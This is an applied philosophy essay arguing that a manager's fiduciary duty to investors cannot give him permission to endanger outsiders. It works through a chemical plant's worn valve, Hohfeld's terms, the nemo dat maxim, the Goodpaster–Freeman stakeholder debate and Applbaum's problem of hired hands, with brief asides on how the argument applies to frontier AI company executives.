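# Whether Fiduciary Duty Can Authorize Managers to Wrong Third Parties

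## Fiduciary duty, permission and the argument at issue

A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it loyally and carefully for that person's benefit rather than their own. Trustees managing a family's money, lawyers acting for clients and directors running companies are all fiduciaries. Company managers also appeal to this duty when their decisions hurt or endanger people outside the firm, saying they owe it to investors to pursue the firm's interests. The dispute is over whether such a duty can make it permissible to treat outsiders in ways that would otherwise wrong them.

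*The ownership model of business ethics* (*Metaphilosophy*, 2005) sets out two opposed positions. The economist Milton Friedman argued that managers are agents of a company's owners, so their sole moral responsibility is to maximise the owners' returns. The philosopher Thomas Pogge found a kind of moral incoherence in this, and suggested that people cannot change their moral obligations by setting up arrangements such as hiring an agent. In *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy*, Mejia (2019) reviews the defenders of shareholder primacy, the view that managers are agents of the shareholders and ought to run the company in their interest. He finds, however, that they agree almost unanimously that the pursuit of profit has moral limits, and he counts Friedman among those who expect managers at least to obey the law and avoid deception, theft and coercion. These writers disagree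 about how much further the limits go.

### What a fiduciary owes, and to whom

Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, explains fiduciary duty as a response to the problem that arises when one person, the principal, hires another, the agent, for a task that requires discretion and cannot fully observe how the agent carries it out. Suppose an estate agent on a 5 per cent commission could raise the price of a house by $1,000 with another $100 of effort. The extra commission is only $50, so the agent will not make the effort. Detailed instructions would not solve this, because nobody can foresee every contingency, and an expert without discretion is hardly worth hiring. Fiduciary law leaves the agent free to act but lets the principal hold him to account afterwards, and the threat of liability is supposed to keep him faithful.

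The duty of loyalty forbids the fiduciary to take the principal's property for himself, and it restricts dealings in which his interests conflict with hers. The duty of care holds him to the standard of a reasonable or prudent person in similar circumstances or, if he has special skills, of a prudent person with those skills. If he breaches either duty, he may have to compensate the principal for her loss, or give up his profit even if it exceeds her loss. The duties are stricter when the principal is more vulnerable. Sitkoff compares a family trust, whose beneficiaries cannot leave, with a listed company, whose shareholders can sell their shares; the law is generally stricter with trustees than with directors.

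All these duties are owed to the principal, so the principal can relax them. A client who has been told all the material facts may consent to a conflict of interest that would otherwise put her lawyer in breach. This power to relax duties has a limit. In *McNeil v. McNeil*, a trust document barred any court from reviewing the trustees' decisions. The Delaware Supreme Court reviewed them anyway, reasoning that a trust without any binding obligation is a trust in name only.

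None of this establishes what a fiduciary may do to a third party, meaning anyone affected by his actions who is neither principal nor agent. The law treats that as a separate relationship. Boise State University's textbook chapter *What is the law of "agency", and why does it matter?* says of torts (civil wrongs such as negligent injury), "A tort is no less harmful when committed by an agent". Its example comes from a Longfellow poem in which John Alden sets out to propose marriage on behalf of a shy friend, Captain Standish. The chapter asks whether a pedestrian could have sued Standish if Alden had ridden at breakneck speed and run into him on the way. That is a real question in agency law, but the errand clearly would not have entitled Alden to run the pedestrian down.

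Mejia notes that some writers reserve "agent" for a person who follows a principal's orders and "fiduciary" for one who exercises independent judgement on someone's behalf. Executives of a large listed company mostly exercise independent judgement, while a manager closely supervised by his employer mostly follows orders. Mejia uses "agent" for both, and the argument below applies to both.

### The plant case

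A chemical plant has a worn valve. Skipping the repair saves the plant's owner $2 million and exposes 500 neighbours to a 1 in 100 chance of death. The neighbours have not agreed and gain nothing from the saving. The owner is not permitted to skip the repair. She hires a manager, gives him the figures and tells him to skip it. He does, and when the neighbours find out, he says he had a duty to serve her interests.

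The expected toll is five deaths, so the owner saves $400,000 per expected death, or $4,000 per neighbour she endangers. But the valve will most likely hold. If one failure would kill all 500, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and the accounts show only a saving.

A single owner giving a direct order is the simplest arrangement. It resembles what Spurgin (2001), in *Do Shareholders Have Obligations to Stakeholders?*, calls the direct model of investment, in which shareholders study a company, buy into it, vote on its course and have managers carry out their wishes. Spurgin thinks the model rarely fits shareholders today, since most hold tiny stakes or buy into funds. The plant case avoids the separate dispute over whether shareholders are principals at all, because its owner plainly is one.

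### Duty, permission and power

In reply, the manager argues from "I had a duty to her" to "I was allowed to do it to them". The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) drew the distinctions that show what is wrong with this inference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rights* (2005) gives them in their standard form.

A person has a *permission* (Hohfeld called it a "privilege") to do something if and only if they have no duty not to do it. Anyone may pick up a shell on a beach, because nobody has a duty to leave it there. A person has a *claim* that someone else act in a certain way if and only if the other person owes them a duty to act that way, as an employer owes an employee a duty to pay her wages. A *power* is the ability to change claims, duties and permissions, one's own or another's. A ship's captain exercises a power when she orders a midshipman to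 scrub the deck, because the order gives him a new duty. A householder exercises a power when he invites a guest in, because he waives his claim that the guest keep out. An *immunity* is protection against someone else's power. You can waive your claim over your computer by lending it out, but nobody else can waive that claim for you.

The plant's owner can give her manager a duty to repaint the tanks by ordering him to do it, and she can waive her own claims, for instance by letting him use her office at weekends. But the claim against being exposed to a lethal risk belongs to the neighbours. Each neighbour can waive their own claim, and each has an immunity against the owner's waiving it. Her order therefore cannot remove the manager's duty to them, even if it gives him a duty to her.

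An order to do wrong may create no duty at all, or it may create one that conflicts with the manager's duty to the neighbours. Either way, the manager lacks permission to act, because a permission is the absence of a duty not to act, and the duty to the neighbours remains. People can acquire permissions from others. A licence to perform surgery, for example, gives its holder a permission that most people lack. But whoever issues the licence must have the power to grant that permission, and the manager has to show who had such power over the neighbours' claims.

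### Wronging, harming and two kinds of defence

Harming people means setting back their interests, while wronging them means violating a claim they hold against you. The two often go together, but not always. If a more efficient plant opens across the river and takes the owner's customers, it harms her, perhaps badly, but does not wrong her, because she had no claim to their business. If the valve holds for thirty years, the neighbours suffer no injury, but on the usual view of such cases the owner and manager wronged them by risking their lives. Philosophers disagree about whether a risk that never materializes wrongs the person exposed to it. The plant case is built on the assumption that it does at these odds and without the neighbours' agreement.

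It also matters whom the claim binds. A worker's claim to wages binds one employer, while a child's claim against abuse, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, binds every other person. The neighbours' claim also binds everyone else, so it binds the manager directly, as it would a contractor or a vandal.

Criminal lawyers distinguish justifications from excuses, and the manager's "I owed it to her" could be either. According to the book chapter *Justification and Excuse* (2011), a person who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was wrong, while a person who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies responsibility for it. Self-defence is the textbook justification and insanity the textbook excuse. In moral argument, an excuse may reduce blame without removing responsibility altogether.

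*Justifications and Excuses* (2004) reports disagreement over whether a person who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief has a justification or only an excuse. A manager who trusted an engineer's careful but wrong report that the valve was sound would be in this position. In *In Defence of Defences*, the legal philosopher John Gardner describes a usage in which a defendant who pleads justification admits the wrong and then defends it. In what follows, "justification" instead means a showing that the act was not wrong.

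According to *Justification as Excuse Plus* (2025), an article in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, an act is justified only if there are reasons in its favour and the reasons against it do not defeat them. The manager can point to $2 million and a promise of loyal service, which are reasons of a sort, but he must also show that the reasons against his act do not defeat them. One of the reasons against it is a claim that neither he nor his employer has the power to waive.

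His reply might work better as an excuse. A man who fears for his job and his family's income may deserve less blame than one who acts from greed. Ignorance can also be an excuse, but only if the person is not to blame for it. Spurgin imagines a driver whose brakes fail after fifteen years and two hundred thousand miles without a service. The driver did not know they were about to fail, but he should have known. The plant's manager was not even ignorant, since he had the figures. An excuse would affect only how harshly we should judge him, and the neighbours would still have been wronged. Managers who cite fiduciary duty usually make a stronger claim, that loyalty to investors made the decision right.

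### The argument in steps

The main objection to that stronger claim runs as follows.

1. Investors may not endanger the public in this way.
2. A manager's authority to act for investors is only what investors can give.
3. Investors cannot give a permission that they lack.
4. So a manager's duty to serve investors supplies no permission to endanger the public in this way.
5. The public's claims bind the manager too, and nothing else releases him from them.
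6. So the manager may not endanger the public in this way.

The third step applies the nemo dat principle, the legal maxim that no one can give what they do not have. Mejia nearly states the whole argument when he writes that fiduciary obligations do not license an agent to do what the principal would be prohibited from doing. If a manager points to an explicit instruction, Mejia's answer is that managers should ask what shareholders who abide by moral norms would want done, not what their actual shareholders want. If the plant's manager asks that question, he repairs the valve. In Spurgin's starker example, a client in serious legal trouble expects his attorney to kill a witness. The attorney's loyalty to the client, however strong, has no bearing on whether he may do so.

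The argument covers prohibitions such as the one against endangering people, but it does not transfer every moral duty of the investors to the manager. Mejia separates obligations that allow no latitude, such as the duty not to murder, from obligations like charity, which everyone has but may fulfill when and how they choose. Investors differ in their means and in the causes they care about, so he concludes that managers should normally pay out the profits and let investors do their own giving, unless enough investors have agreed otherwise. Under this argument, a manager may therefore run the plant for profit and give none of the proceeds away.

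Defenders of rival views reject different steps of the argument. Those who think that a professional role can permit harm to outsiders reject the second step, because they hold that a manager's authority comes partly from the office and from whatever justifies having such an office, and not only from investors. Those who think that shareholders are not the managers' principals also reject the second step, but because they deny that the authority came from shareholders at all. Those who hold that protecting the public is the state's job reject the first step wherever the law allows the risk, since they think that investors who follow the state's rules have done all that they owe. Those who think that the wrong belongs to the person acted for can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth, because they think that the neighbours' complaint is against the owner and not against the man who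 carried out her order.

Other replies do not dispute the theory of agency. A manager might say that a promise to investors is weighty enough to override the public's claims, which amounts to saying that something does release him from them. If there are many investors, he might say that each of them may impose a tiny risk on others and that together they may impose a large one. Or he might say that the public would agree to the risk if asked. In either of the last two replies, he would be arguing that the endangerment was permissible after all.

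The executives of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in the position of the plant's manager, with their investors as the owner and everyone else as the neighbours. These companies tell investors that their technology could be catastrophic for people who have not invested. If an executive cut short a model's safety testing to get it to market and cited a duty to investors, each step of the argument would apply to that defence. But the argument assumes, without proving, that the endangerment is impermissible. This is easy to accept in the plant case, because the odds are known, the neighbours gain nothing and $2 million would remove the danger. With AI, people dispute how likely a catastrophe is, how much the public stands to gain, and whether one company's restraint would lower the risk while its competitors carried on. An executive who could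 win those disputes would have shown that the first step is false of AI, and would not need to mention fiduciary duty.

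## The view that investors cannot give managers a permission they lack

The maxim in the argument's third step, in full *nemo dat quod non habet*, comes from property law, where lawyers use it to settle who owns stolen or misappropriated goods. John Locke used the same idea to argue for limits on government, and in 1991 the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster applied it to managers.

### From stolen goods to political power

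Suppose a thief steals a bicycle and sells it to a student, who pays a fair price and suspects nothing. The student does not own the bicycle, because the thief had no title (legally recognised ownership) to pass on. Thomas (2025), in *Nemo dat and theft*, calls this the basic rule on title in English and Welsh law. The thief has usually disappeared or is not worth suing, so the dispute is between two innocent people, and the basic rule favours the original owner. Kochan, in *Dealing with Dirty Deeds*, connects the nemo dat maxim with authority more generally. A man who sold his house yesterday cannot sell it again today, just as he cannot sell the Golden Gate Bridge, because he lacks the authority to sell either.

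The rule has exceptions, and a manager might hope that one of them applies to him. The law firm DWF's article *we dont buy any car com* quotes Lord Denning's remark in a 1949 case that two principles have competed in English law. One protects property, and the other protects commerce by giving good title to a person who buys in good faith, for value and without notice of the defect in title. English law used to give honest buyers good title to goods sold in certain open markets. One man bought a Gainsborough and a Reynolds in Bermondsey Market for £145 and took them to Sotheby's for valuation in early 1993. Thieves had taken the paintings from Lincoln's Inn, but the open-market exception gave him good title. Parliament abolished that exception in 1994.

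American law still distinguishes thieves from swindlers. A thief cannot pass on title to goods, but a swindler who tricks the owner into handing them over can give good title to an honest buyer. *Transfer of Personal Property by a Nonowner* defends a similar distinction between stolen and entrusted goods on economic grounds. Buyers would be afraid to buy if unknown owners could reclaim their honest purchases, and owners would hesitate to entrust goods to anyone if the law did not protect the goods' value.

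These exceptions do not help the plant's manager. The honest buyer gets his title from a rule of law, since the thief has none to give. That rule protects people who did not know about the theft, whereas the manager had the figures on the valve. An owner who entrusts goods to a dealer has chosen that dealer, but the neighbours entrusted nothing to the plant's owner. A court can let a buyer keep a bicycle and leave the original owner to pursue the rogue for its price. It cannot transfer a neighbour's claim not to be killed in this way, because the claim is of no use to anyone else.

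Locke made the point about political power in section 135 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that a legislature has only the power that people held before they formed a society and then gave up to it, and that nobody can transfer more power than he has. No one has an arbitrary power to take another person's life or property, so citizens cannot give one to a legislature. Locke did think that people outside any society may punish wrongdoers and that they hand this right over to the state, so on his view a magistrate who jails a thief uses a right that citizens once had. Robert Nozick later agreed that people do not gain new rights merely by combining.

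Locke's legislature resembles the manager more closely than the thief does, because it holds power over people rather than things. Locke describes that power as fiduciary, meaning that it is held in trust for certain ends. On his account, a trust is limited both by the purposes its creators choose and by the powers they have to give. A manager who appeals to fiduciary duty usually has the purposes in mind, but the objection is that investors cannot give managers a power they lack.

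### Goodpaster and the stakeholder paradox

*Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (Goodpaster 1991) examines the popular idea that managers bring ethics into their decisions by considering stakeholders. The management scholar R. Edward Freeman defined a stakeholder in 1984 as any group or individual who can affect, or is affected by, the achievement of an organisation's objectives. Goodpaster separates stakeholder analysis, which finds out who is affected and how, from stakeholder synthesis, which turns that information into a decision. The plant's manager could compile an excellent analysis, covering all 500 neighbours and the risk to each, and then skip the repair. Goodpaster grants in a note that drawing up the list takes imagination and can lead a manager to care about the people on it, but says it need not.

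A manager who makes a strategic synthesis considers stakeholders because of what they can do to the company. He repairs the valve if the neighbours might sue, and he may ignore them if they are too poor or too disorganised to cause trouble. Goodpaster quotes Freeman as accepting that, in practice, managers must be willing to ignore groups with little or no impact on the corporation. He also quotes the philosopher John Ladd, who wrote in 1970 that a formal organisation takes account of individuals' interests only as limits on how it can operate. Goodpaster writes in his abstract that this approach appears to yield "business without ethics".

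In a multi-fiduciary synthesis, the manager owes every stakeholder the kind of loyalty he owes shareholders, and the result appears to be "ethics without business". A person can owe loyalty to several parties at once. A trustee for three siblings owes it to all of them, and the law has him treat them impartially. This counts against Daniel Palmer's argument, quoted in *The Stakeholder Paradox*, an online guide for project managers, that the synthesis is logically impossible because the manager would have to put shareholders above other stakeholders and other stakeholders above shareholders. But the siblings share one fund, and whoever set up the trust chose all three to benefit from it. The plant's owner invested on the understanding that the manager would work for her, and equal loyalty to everyone would make her one claimant among more than 500.

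A better argument for multi-fiduciary duties starts from the purpose of fiduciary duties. If the law imposes fiduciary duties to stop people from exploiting those who depend on them, then some employees and neighbours qualify for that protection, since they may depend on a manager's decisions as heavily as any shareholder does. The plant's neighbours are certainly vulnerable, but their vulnerability most plainly supports a duty not to endanger them. The manager can owe them that duty without also having to promote their interests in general, for example by finding them better jobs or raising the value of their houses.

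Goodpaster called this difficulty the stakeholder paradox. As *The Stakeholder Paradox* quotes him, "It seems essential, yet in some ways illegitimate" to guide corporate decisions by ethical values that go beyond strategy and treat managers as fiduciaries for all stakeholders. It seems essential because a manager who considers outsiders only when they can hurt the firm is not acting ethically. It seems illegitimate because shareholders entrusted the manager with their money, and these values would sometimes require him to put others ahead of them.

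Goodpaster's solution is that managers have duties to all stakeholders but a fiduciary duty only to shareholders. His example is General Motors, which in the 1980s planned to replace two Detroit plants with a new one that required clearing about 500 acres in an area called Poletown. He thinks most people would agree that the company had to take the residents' interests seriously, although it was not their fiduciary. He says that managers may never have promised customers, employees or suppliers a return on investment, but are still obliged not to injure, lie to or cheat them, whether or not this suits the stockholders.

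Under the nemo dat principle, managers who meet such obligations do not betray the shareholders. In Goodpaster's version, investors may not expect managers to act against the ethical expectations of the community. If the plant's owner complains that the manager spent $2 million of her money on strangers, the manager can reply that the owner was never entitled to that saving. Goodpaster suggests in a note that the principle might extend to clients and professionals in law, medicine, education, government and religion, where ethical standards normally embody the community's expectations.

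### Expectations and permissions

Goodpaster's version and the third step of the argument are easy to confuse because they share a Latin name. Goodpaster's is about what investors may expect of managers, judged by the community's ethical expectations, while the third step is about what investors can permit managers to do to outsiders.

Goodpaster's principle and the permission version can differ in what they imply. Suppose the plant's owner never asks the manager to skip the repair, but he skips it to improve his chance of a bonus. Goodpaster's principle implies that she could not have expected this of him. It does not by itself settle whether he was permitted to do it, although the community's expectations presumably apply to him as well. According to the permission version, his position as her manager gives him no permission to skip the repair, whether or not she asked.

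The word "expect" can mean to predict or to demand. Neighbours who have lived beside a badly run plant for thirty years may well predict another leak, but that does not mean they have agreed to it. Goodpaster evidently uses the word in the sense of "demand". In *Times of Insight* (2022), he recalls that the early effort to widen companies' moral concern drew on the consideration, respect, honesty and integrity that people expect of one another.

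Even the demands a community actually makes can be too lax. A town that depends on the plant for jobs might regard complaints about the valve as disloyal, and the people most at risk might have little influence over local opinion. If the principle refers to whatever the town demands, the manager could satisfy it and still wrong the people most at risk. If it refers to what the neighbours are entitled to demand, it comes close to the permission version, because people are entitled to demand that others respect their claims. Goodpaster's later work gives him reason to prefer the second interpretation. In *Times of Insight* he criticises both sides of the debate between stockholder and stakeholder theories for appealing to people's interests without any account of what is good for human beings. His example is a maker of violent video games that lets market choices override other concerns about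 what is good for its customers.

The difference is clearer with a new technology, because a community may not yet have formed expectations about it. Few members of the public have a settled view of how much testing an AI model needs before release, so an executive who consulted only existing expectations might find little to stop him. Under the permission version, the public's silence on testing does not help him, because he still has to say who released him from people's claims against being endangered.

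The permission version is therefore the stronger of the two, and Goodpaster's version largely follows from it. If investors cannot release a manager from his duties to outsiders, and nobody else has released him, then an act that violates those duties remains wrong, and investors cannot legitimately expect anyone to do it.

The word "giving" can mislead, however, because a person can give a permission without losing anything. The thief no longer has the bicycle once he sells it, but the plant's owner can still use her office after she lets her manager use it. The maxim also sets only an upper limit, since a person may be unable to pass on even what she has. A licensed driver, for example, cannot pass her permission to drive on to a friend by lending him her licence.

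### Freeman's reply and the defence of the paradox

Freeman replied in 1994 that there is no stakeholder paradox. He argued that it appears only to people who accept what he called the Separation Thesis, the idea that business and ethics are separate subjects, so that a business decision can be described without any moral content and the ethics added afterwards. They see the duty to shareholders as the business part of a manager's job and everything owed to other people as an ethical intrusion. Freeman thought that the separation suited academics in both fields. He wanted to drop it and to stop treating shareholders' claims as different in kind from everyone else's. He preferred to call shareholders "financiers" because he thought "owners" biased the discussion towards them. He added that Goodpaster's positive account of corporations did not need the Separation Thesis, a point he credited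 to the philosopher Patricia Werhane.

If Freeman is right, the manager's defence looks weaker from the start. The manager had treated "I owed it to her" as a business reason, separate from morality, that the neighbours' claims would have to override. Without a separate sphere of business, the duty to the owner is one moral duty among others, and its content depends on what she could rightly ask. One principle Freeman proposes gives each stakeholder control over their own interests, and he explains that it stops any stakeholder from selling another into virtual slavery. That is close to the nemo dat principle. Freeman and Goodpaster disagree about whether shareholders have a special claim on the manager's loyalty, but neither lets shareholders dispose of other people's claims.

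John Boatright had attacked the paradox by denying that shareholders are the managers' principals in the relevant sense. *In Defense of a Paradox* (1994), by Goodpaster and Thomas Holloran, replies to him, first on the law and then on the morality. They defend the paradox as a limit on practical reason that is not necessarily regrettable, and they say that some paradoxes are better preserved than resolved. In a note, they cite Thomas Nagel's puzzle about why a person's respect for others from his own position should not give way to a respect that is the same from every position. A manager has a particular relationship with his investors and still has to respect everyone else, and Goodpaster and Holloran do not want a theory that removes this tension by dropping either one.

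A brief remark in another note is more useful to the argument against the manager. The American Law Institute's principles of corporate governance subject a company's pursuit of profit to legal and ethical limits, and Goodpaster and Holloran stress that these limits constrain the objective and are not additional objectives.

Suppose the plant's manager treats the neighbours' safety as a second objective and values each life at $10 million. The five expected deaths count as a $50 million loss, so he pays $2 million for the repair. If the repair cost $60 million, he would skip it and leave 500 people exposed to the same 1 in 100 chance of death. If their safety is a constraint, the higher cost does not entitle him to skip the repair. He can pay for it, close the plant, or ask the neighbours what they would accept in return for bearing the risk, since $60 million comes to $120,000 for each of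 them. Many philosophers accept that constraints can be overridden when enough is at stake, but a saving for one owner is unlikely to qualify.

Goodpaster's later work gives a different reason why loyalty to investors cannot authorise wrongs to outsiders. *Human Dignity and the Common Good* (2017) argues that management's fiduciary duty to shareholders and its obligations to other stakeholders rest on the same two values. *Times of Insight* adds that, in the Catholic social tradition he draws on, a community may never sacrifice an individual's dignity for its own good. If the fiduciary duty exists because of human dignity, a manager cannot use it to justify treating people as if they had none. This argument does not assume that shareholders transfer their authority to managers, so it could persuade someone who doubts that they do. It does require accepting Goodpaster's account of where fiduciary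 duties come from, which an economist who regards them as a remedy for poor supervision may reject.

### Whether managers inherit investors' obligations

The nemo dat principle concerns only what a manager does not receive. Hasko von Kriegstein went further in 2016, arguing that managers inherit the obligations of the shareholders they act for.

The difference matters when an obligation binds only the principal. Suppose the plant's owner promised the neighbours a warning siren before she hired the manager, who promised them nothing himself. Under the nemo dat principle, she cannot release him from his duties to the neighbours, but he may have no personal duty to provide the siren. If he inherits her obligation, he has to install the siren.

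In property law, a buyer whose new garden has a public footpath across it generally has to put up with the footpath, because the seller could not sell the land free of it. Similarly, a manager who takes over the running of a plant could be said to take control of the owner's money subject to what the owner has already promised to do with it. On this view, the manager inherits the owner's obligations because the nemo dat principle applies to her resources. She could not rightly spend the siren money on something else, so she cannot authorise the manager to do so.

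Managers cannot inherit all of their investors' obligations, however. One shareholder in a listed company may have promised her father never to profit from alcohol, while another has promised to fund a hospital. No manager could discover all such obligations, and some would conflict. Mejia avoids part of this problem by separating strict duties from charity, which he leaves to investors. But a promise to one's father is a strict duty, and it seems absurd that a brewery's managers should inherit it because the shareholder failed to sell her shares. More plausibly, managers inherit obligations that attach to the business or that all its investors share.

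The argument against the plant's manager does not depend on his inheriting the company's obligations, because he already had a duty to the neighbours before he took the job. Inheritance would matter more where a company has made specific commitments. For instance, if a frontier AI company had promised outside researchers access to its models before release, a new chief executive would be responsible for keeping that promise despite having promised nothing personally.

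### The surgeon and the blaster

Critics of the nemo dat principle can point to agents who clearly may do what their principals may not. A woman whose father needs a heart operation may not perform it herself, but the surgeon she hires may. A landowner with no training or licence to use explosives may not blow up a boulder in her field, but she may hire a licensed blaster to do it. These cases would refute the nemo dat principle if it meant that agents may do only what their principals may do.

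When a daughter hires a surgeon to operate on her father, the surgeon's permission depends on the father's consent and on the surgeon's own skill and licence. Consent would not be enough without them. If the father hires the surgeon himself, the surgeon may still operate. If the father is competent and refuses, the surgeon may not operate, however much the daughter pays. If he is unconscious and has named his daughter to decide for him, her decision counts, but only because he gave her that authority. Without it, she contributes only a fee and some instructions.

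A blaster who destroyed a landowner's boulder without asking would wrong her, but by hiring him she waives her claim to have it left alone. His licence lifts the general ban on using explosives, and his skill protects the people next door. He needs permission from more than one source, and the landowner can give only her own. If she gave the same order to an untrained labourer, her waiver would be just as valid, but the labourer still would not be permitted to light the fuse.

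The blaster's case also looks less like a counterexample when we describe it by the risk to the neighbours. Suppose an untrained person would expose them to a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious injury, and a professional to a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Neither the landowner nor the blaster may impose the larger risk. The smaller risk might be low enough that nobody has a claim against it, in which case the landowner may impose it by hiring the blaster. A ban on her doing the blasting herself therefore need not stop her from hiring someone who can do it safely.

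The nemo dat principle should therefore be limited to what agency itself confers. Becoming someone's agent gives a person no permission against outsiders that the principal lacked, but the agent may have permissions from other sources. Mejia's statement is already limited in this way, since it concerns only what fiduciary obligations license. The narrower principle also explains why investors who know nothing about chemistry may own a chemical plant. They may hire people who can run it safely, and those people may do things that would be reckless for the investors to do.

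The plant's manager cannot rely on any of the sources of permission in these examples. His skill does not help the neighbours, because they still face a 1 in 100 chance of death when he leaves the worn valve in place. The neighbours have not consented. If he has a licence to operate the plant, he would have to show that it covers running the plant with a valve he knows is worn. An executive of a frontier AI company may also point to its engineers' expertise, which is a good reason to let them, rather than the company's investors, train a powerful model. But that expertise supports a permission only so far as it makes the public safer, and it has not removed the danger if the company still warns of catastrophe after the engineers have done their work.

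Once the principle is narrowed, the argument depends more on its fifth step, that nothing else releases the manager from his duties to the public. Skill, licence and consent may not be the only other sources of permission. A reader who rejects Locke's claim that individuals have a natural right to punish still has to explain why a judge may send a man to prison when the citizens she serves may not lock him up themselves. One explanation is that the judge's office carries permissions of its own. If so, there is a question of whether a manager's office does too.

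## The view that a professional role can permit harm to outsiders

*Role morality* is the idea that an occupation or office changes what its holder may or must do. People who think a judge's office itself gives her certain permissions often also think a defence lawyer's role lets him treat a witness in ways that would be wrong outside a courtroom. If role morality extends to managers, the argument's second step fails.

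### The lawyer and the truthful witness

Suppose a woman testifies that she saw the accused run out of a burning warehouse. The accused has told his lawyer in confidence that she is right. The lawyer nevertheless gets her to admit, truthfully, that it was dark, that she had left her glasses at home and that she had been drinking. The jury stops believing her, and the local paper makes her sound like a drunk. A friend of the accused would wrong her by setting out to discredit her around town, but most lawyers think the lawyer in court did his job.

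In *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), the legal scholar Charles Fried asked whether a good lawyer can be a good person, and answered by comparing the lawyer to a friend. Fried argued that we may give our friends time and help that strangers need more, without first having to show that our friends deserve it. In his view, a lawyer is a friend for a limited purpose, who adopts the client's interests as his own although the client need not do the same for him. Without such help, many people could not use their legal rights.

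This explains why a lawyer may work for an unpleasant client when worthier people need lawyers too. It is less helpful in the case of the witness. I may spend Saturday helping a friend move house instead of volunteering at a hospital, but I may not ruin a stranger's reputation for my friend's sake. Fried accepted a limit of this kind. He thought a lawyer may exploit the legal system for a client even if the result is unjust, but may not personally harm someone else on the client's behalf.

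The better defence of the cross-examination comes from the adversary system, in which opposing lawyers each make one side's case and a judge or jury decides. A lawyer who held back whenever he thought his client guilty would in effect convict him before the trial, on untested evidence. Innocent clients who looked guilty would suffer too. The witness would want a determined lawyer if the police charged her. On this view, we should judge the rules of criminal defence by whether they serve everyone, including witnesses, and the lawyer by whether he kept to the rules.

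Lawyers have followed confidentiality rules even when doing so greatly harmed others. Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, retells a case from upstate New York in 1973. Robert Garrow, on trial for murder, told his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, that he had killed two other teenagers and where he had hidden the bodies. The lawyers went to the woods and confirmed this, then kept the secret for months while the victims' parents begged for news. They received hate mail and death threats. But a judge and a professional committee praised Belge's commitment to his obligations, and Armani said that there is no real justice system if a client cannot speak freely to his lawyer.

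A manager can similarly argue that competitive markets give people cheaper and better goods because each firm tries to beat its rivals, and that he would do his part badly if he stopped to weigh everyone's interests before each decision. The plant's neighbours themselves buy things made in other people's plants. He might therefore say that they should judge the system by its results and him by whether he did a manager's job.

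### The executioner of Paris

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) examines such defences across law, business and government. He imagines two neighbouring countries. In Badland, people pursue their own advantage by any trick the rules do not punish, and one person dumps toxic waste near another's garden. The people of Roland have the same motives, but each appoints a trustee to advance his interests and serves as trustee for somebody else. The same frauds and poisonings occur in Roland, but everyone there is proud of having fulfilled a duty to a client.

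Applbaum asks how a professional can be obligated to do for a client what would be wrong if he did it for himself, and calls this the problem of hired hands. He also separates two things a professional may need to justify. One is ignoring some of the reasons that ordinarily count, as when a lawyer does not consider whether society would be better off with his client in jail. The other is violating someone. Fried's friendship argument is mostly about ignoring reasons, but the plant's manager needs a justification for violating someone.

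Applbaum's main example, first published in *Professional Detachment* (1995), is Charles-Henri Sanson, executioner of Paris under Louis XVI. Sanson kept his post through the Revolution, executing the king and later Robespierre. He served each faction that came to power, often by executing members of the one before. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"*, notes from a philosophy of law course, summarises the debate Applbaum constructs between Sanson and the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier.

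Mercier objects that Sanson kills people for pay. Sanson replies that a court decides who dies, and that an executioner who acted on his own opinion of each sentence would replace the rule of law with his whims. Mercier answers that the law may require executions, but it does not require any particular man to become an executioner. Sanson says that he has judged the role as a whole and found it worthy, because without a state monopoly on killing there would be mobs. If the state became too unstable to keep order, he would resign. He even defends executing innocent people whom an authorised court has condemned.

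Mercier's best point is that he asked Sanson only to refuse some executions, not to kill anyone the courts had spared. Sanson answers that refusing some would change the ones he still performed, because he would then be killing only the people he personally condemned, which would make him an assassin.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on the court. Ordinarily, a court with authority over the accused has heard the evidence before the executioner acts. During the Terror the hearings became a sham, and Sanson kept working. Nobody with authority over the plant's neighbours has heard their case. The owner alone has decided what should happen to them, and saves $2 million as a result.

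### Whether rules, consent or authority can supply the permission

Applbaum concludes that roles ordinarily cannot "mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. He argues this by testing the defences professionals offer, several of which seem convincing only because people confuse them with similar ideas.

Some professionals appeal to the rules of the game. A campaign strategist who smears an opponent may correctly say that the rules of politics allow it. Applbaum replies that the rules of a practice may be good or bad. Sanson's case shows that a role can exist, and that a man can perform it well, even when it requires him to do terrible things. The best response to Applbaum is that rules made by legitimate institutions deserve some respect even when they are flawed, as flawed laws do. But that response works best for rules that require something, because a strategist can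 fully respect a rule that merely allows him to lie and still tell the truth.

Others say that the people they harm have consented. But a candidate may well expect her opponents to slander her without having agreed to it. Applbaum thinks that professional life seldom meets the conditions for tacit consent, which people give through conduct rather than words. Poker players agree to be bluffed by sitting down at the table, and they can leave. Two experienced negotiators may be in a similar position. The plant's neighbours, however, did nothing to signal consent, and most of them could leave only by selling their houses.

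Applbaum thinks the principle of fair play is more promising. Philosophers normally use it to explain obligations. If I willingly benefit from a scheme in which others carry burdens, I should carry my share. Applbaum uses it to explain permissions, arguing that someone who has willingly profited from a practice that allows sharp tactics may have no complaint when another participant uses them on her. For example, a company that routinely bluffs its suppliers can hardly protest when a supplier bluffs back.

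The manager's best appeal to fair play would be that the neighbours benefit from a competitive economy. They do, but they would have the same economy if he repaired the valve, so he would not be free-riding on anyone by repairing it. Fair play makes sense of tactics that participants use on one another, but the neighbours have never saved money by endangering him or the owner.

A fourth defence, based on the social construction of actions, is that a practice creates new kinds of act, so that a lawyer who misleads a jury is advocating, not lying. This is partly right. In the constructed debate, Sanson says that any vengeful citizen could have killed Robespierre but only he could execute him, and a court's sentence is a morally relevant difference between the two. Applbaum replies that the old description still applies alongside the new one. A man who executes someone also kills him, and a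 manager who enters the valve in his accounts as "deferred maintenance" has still endangered the neighbours.

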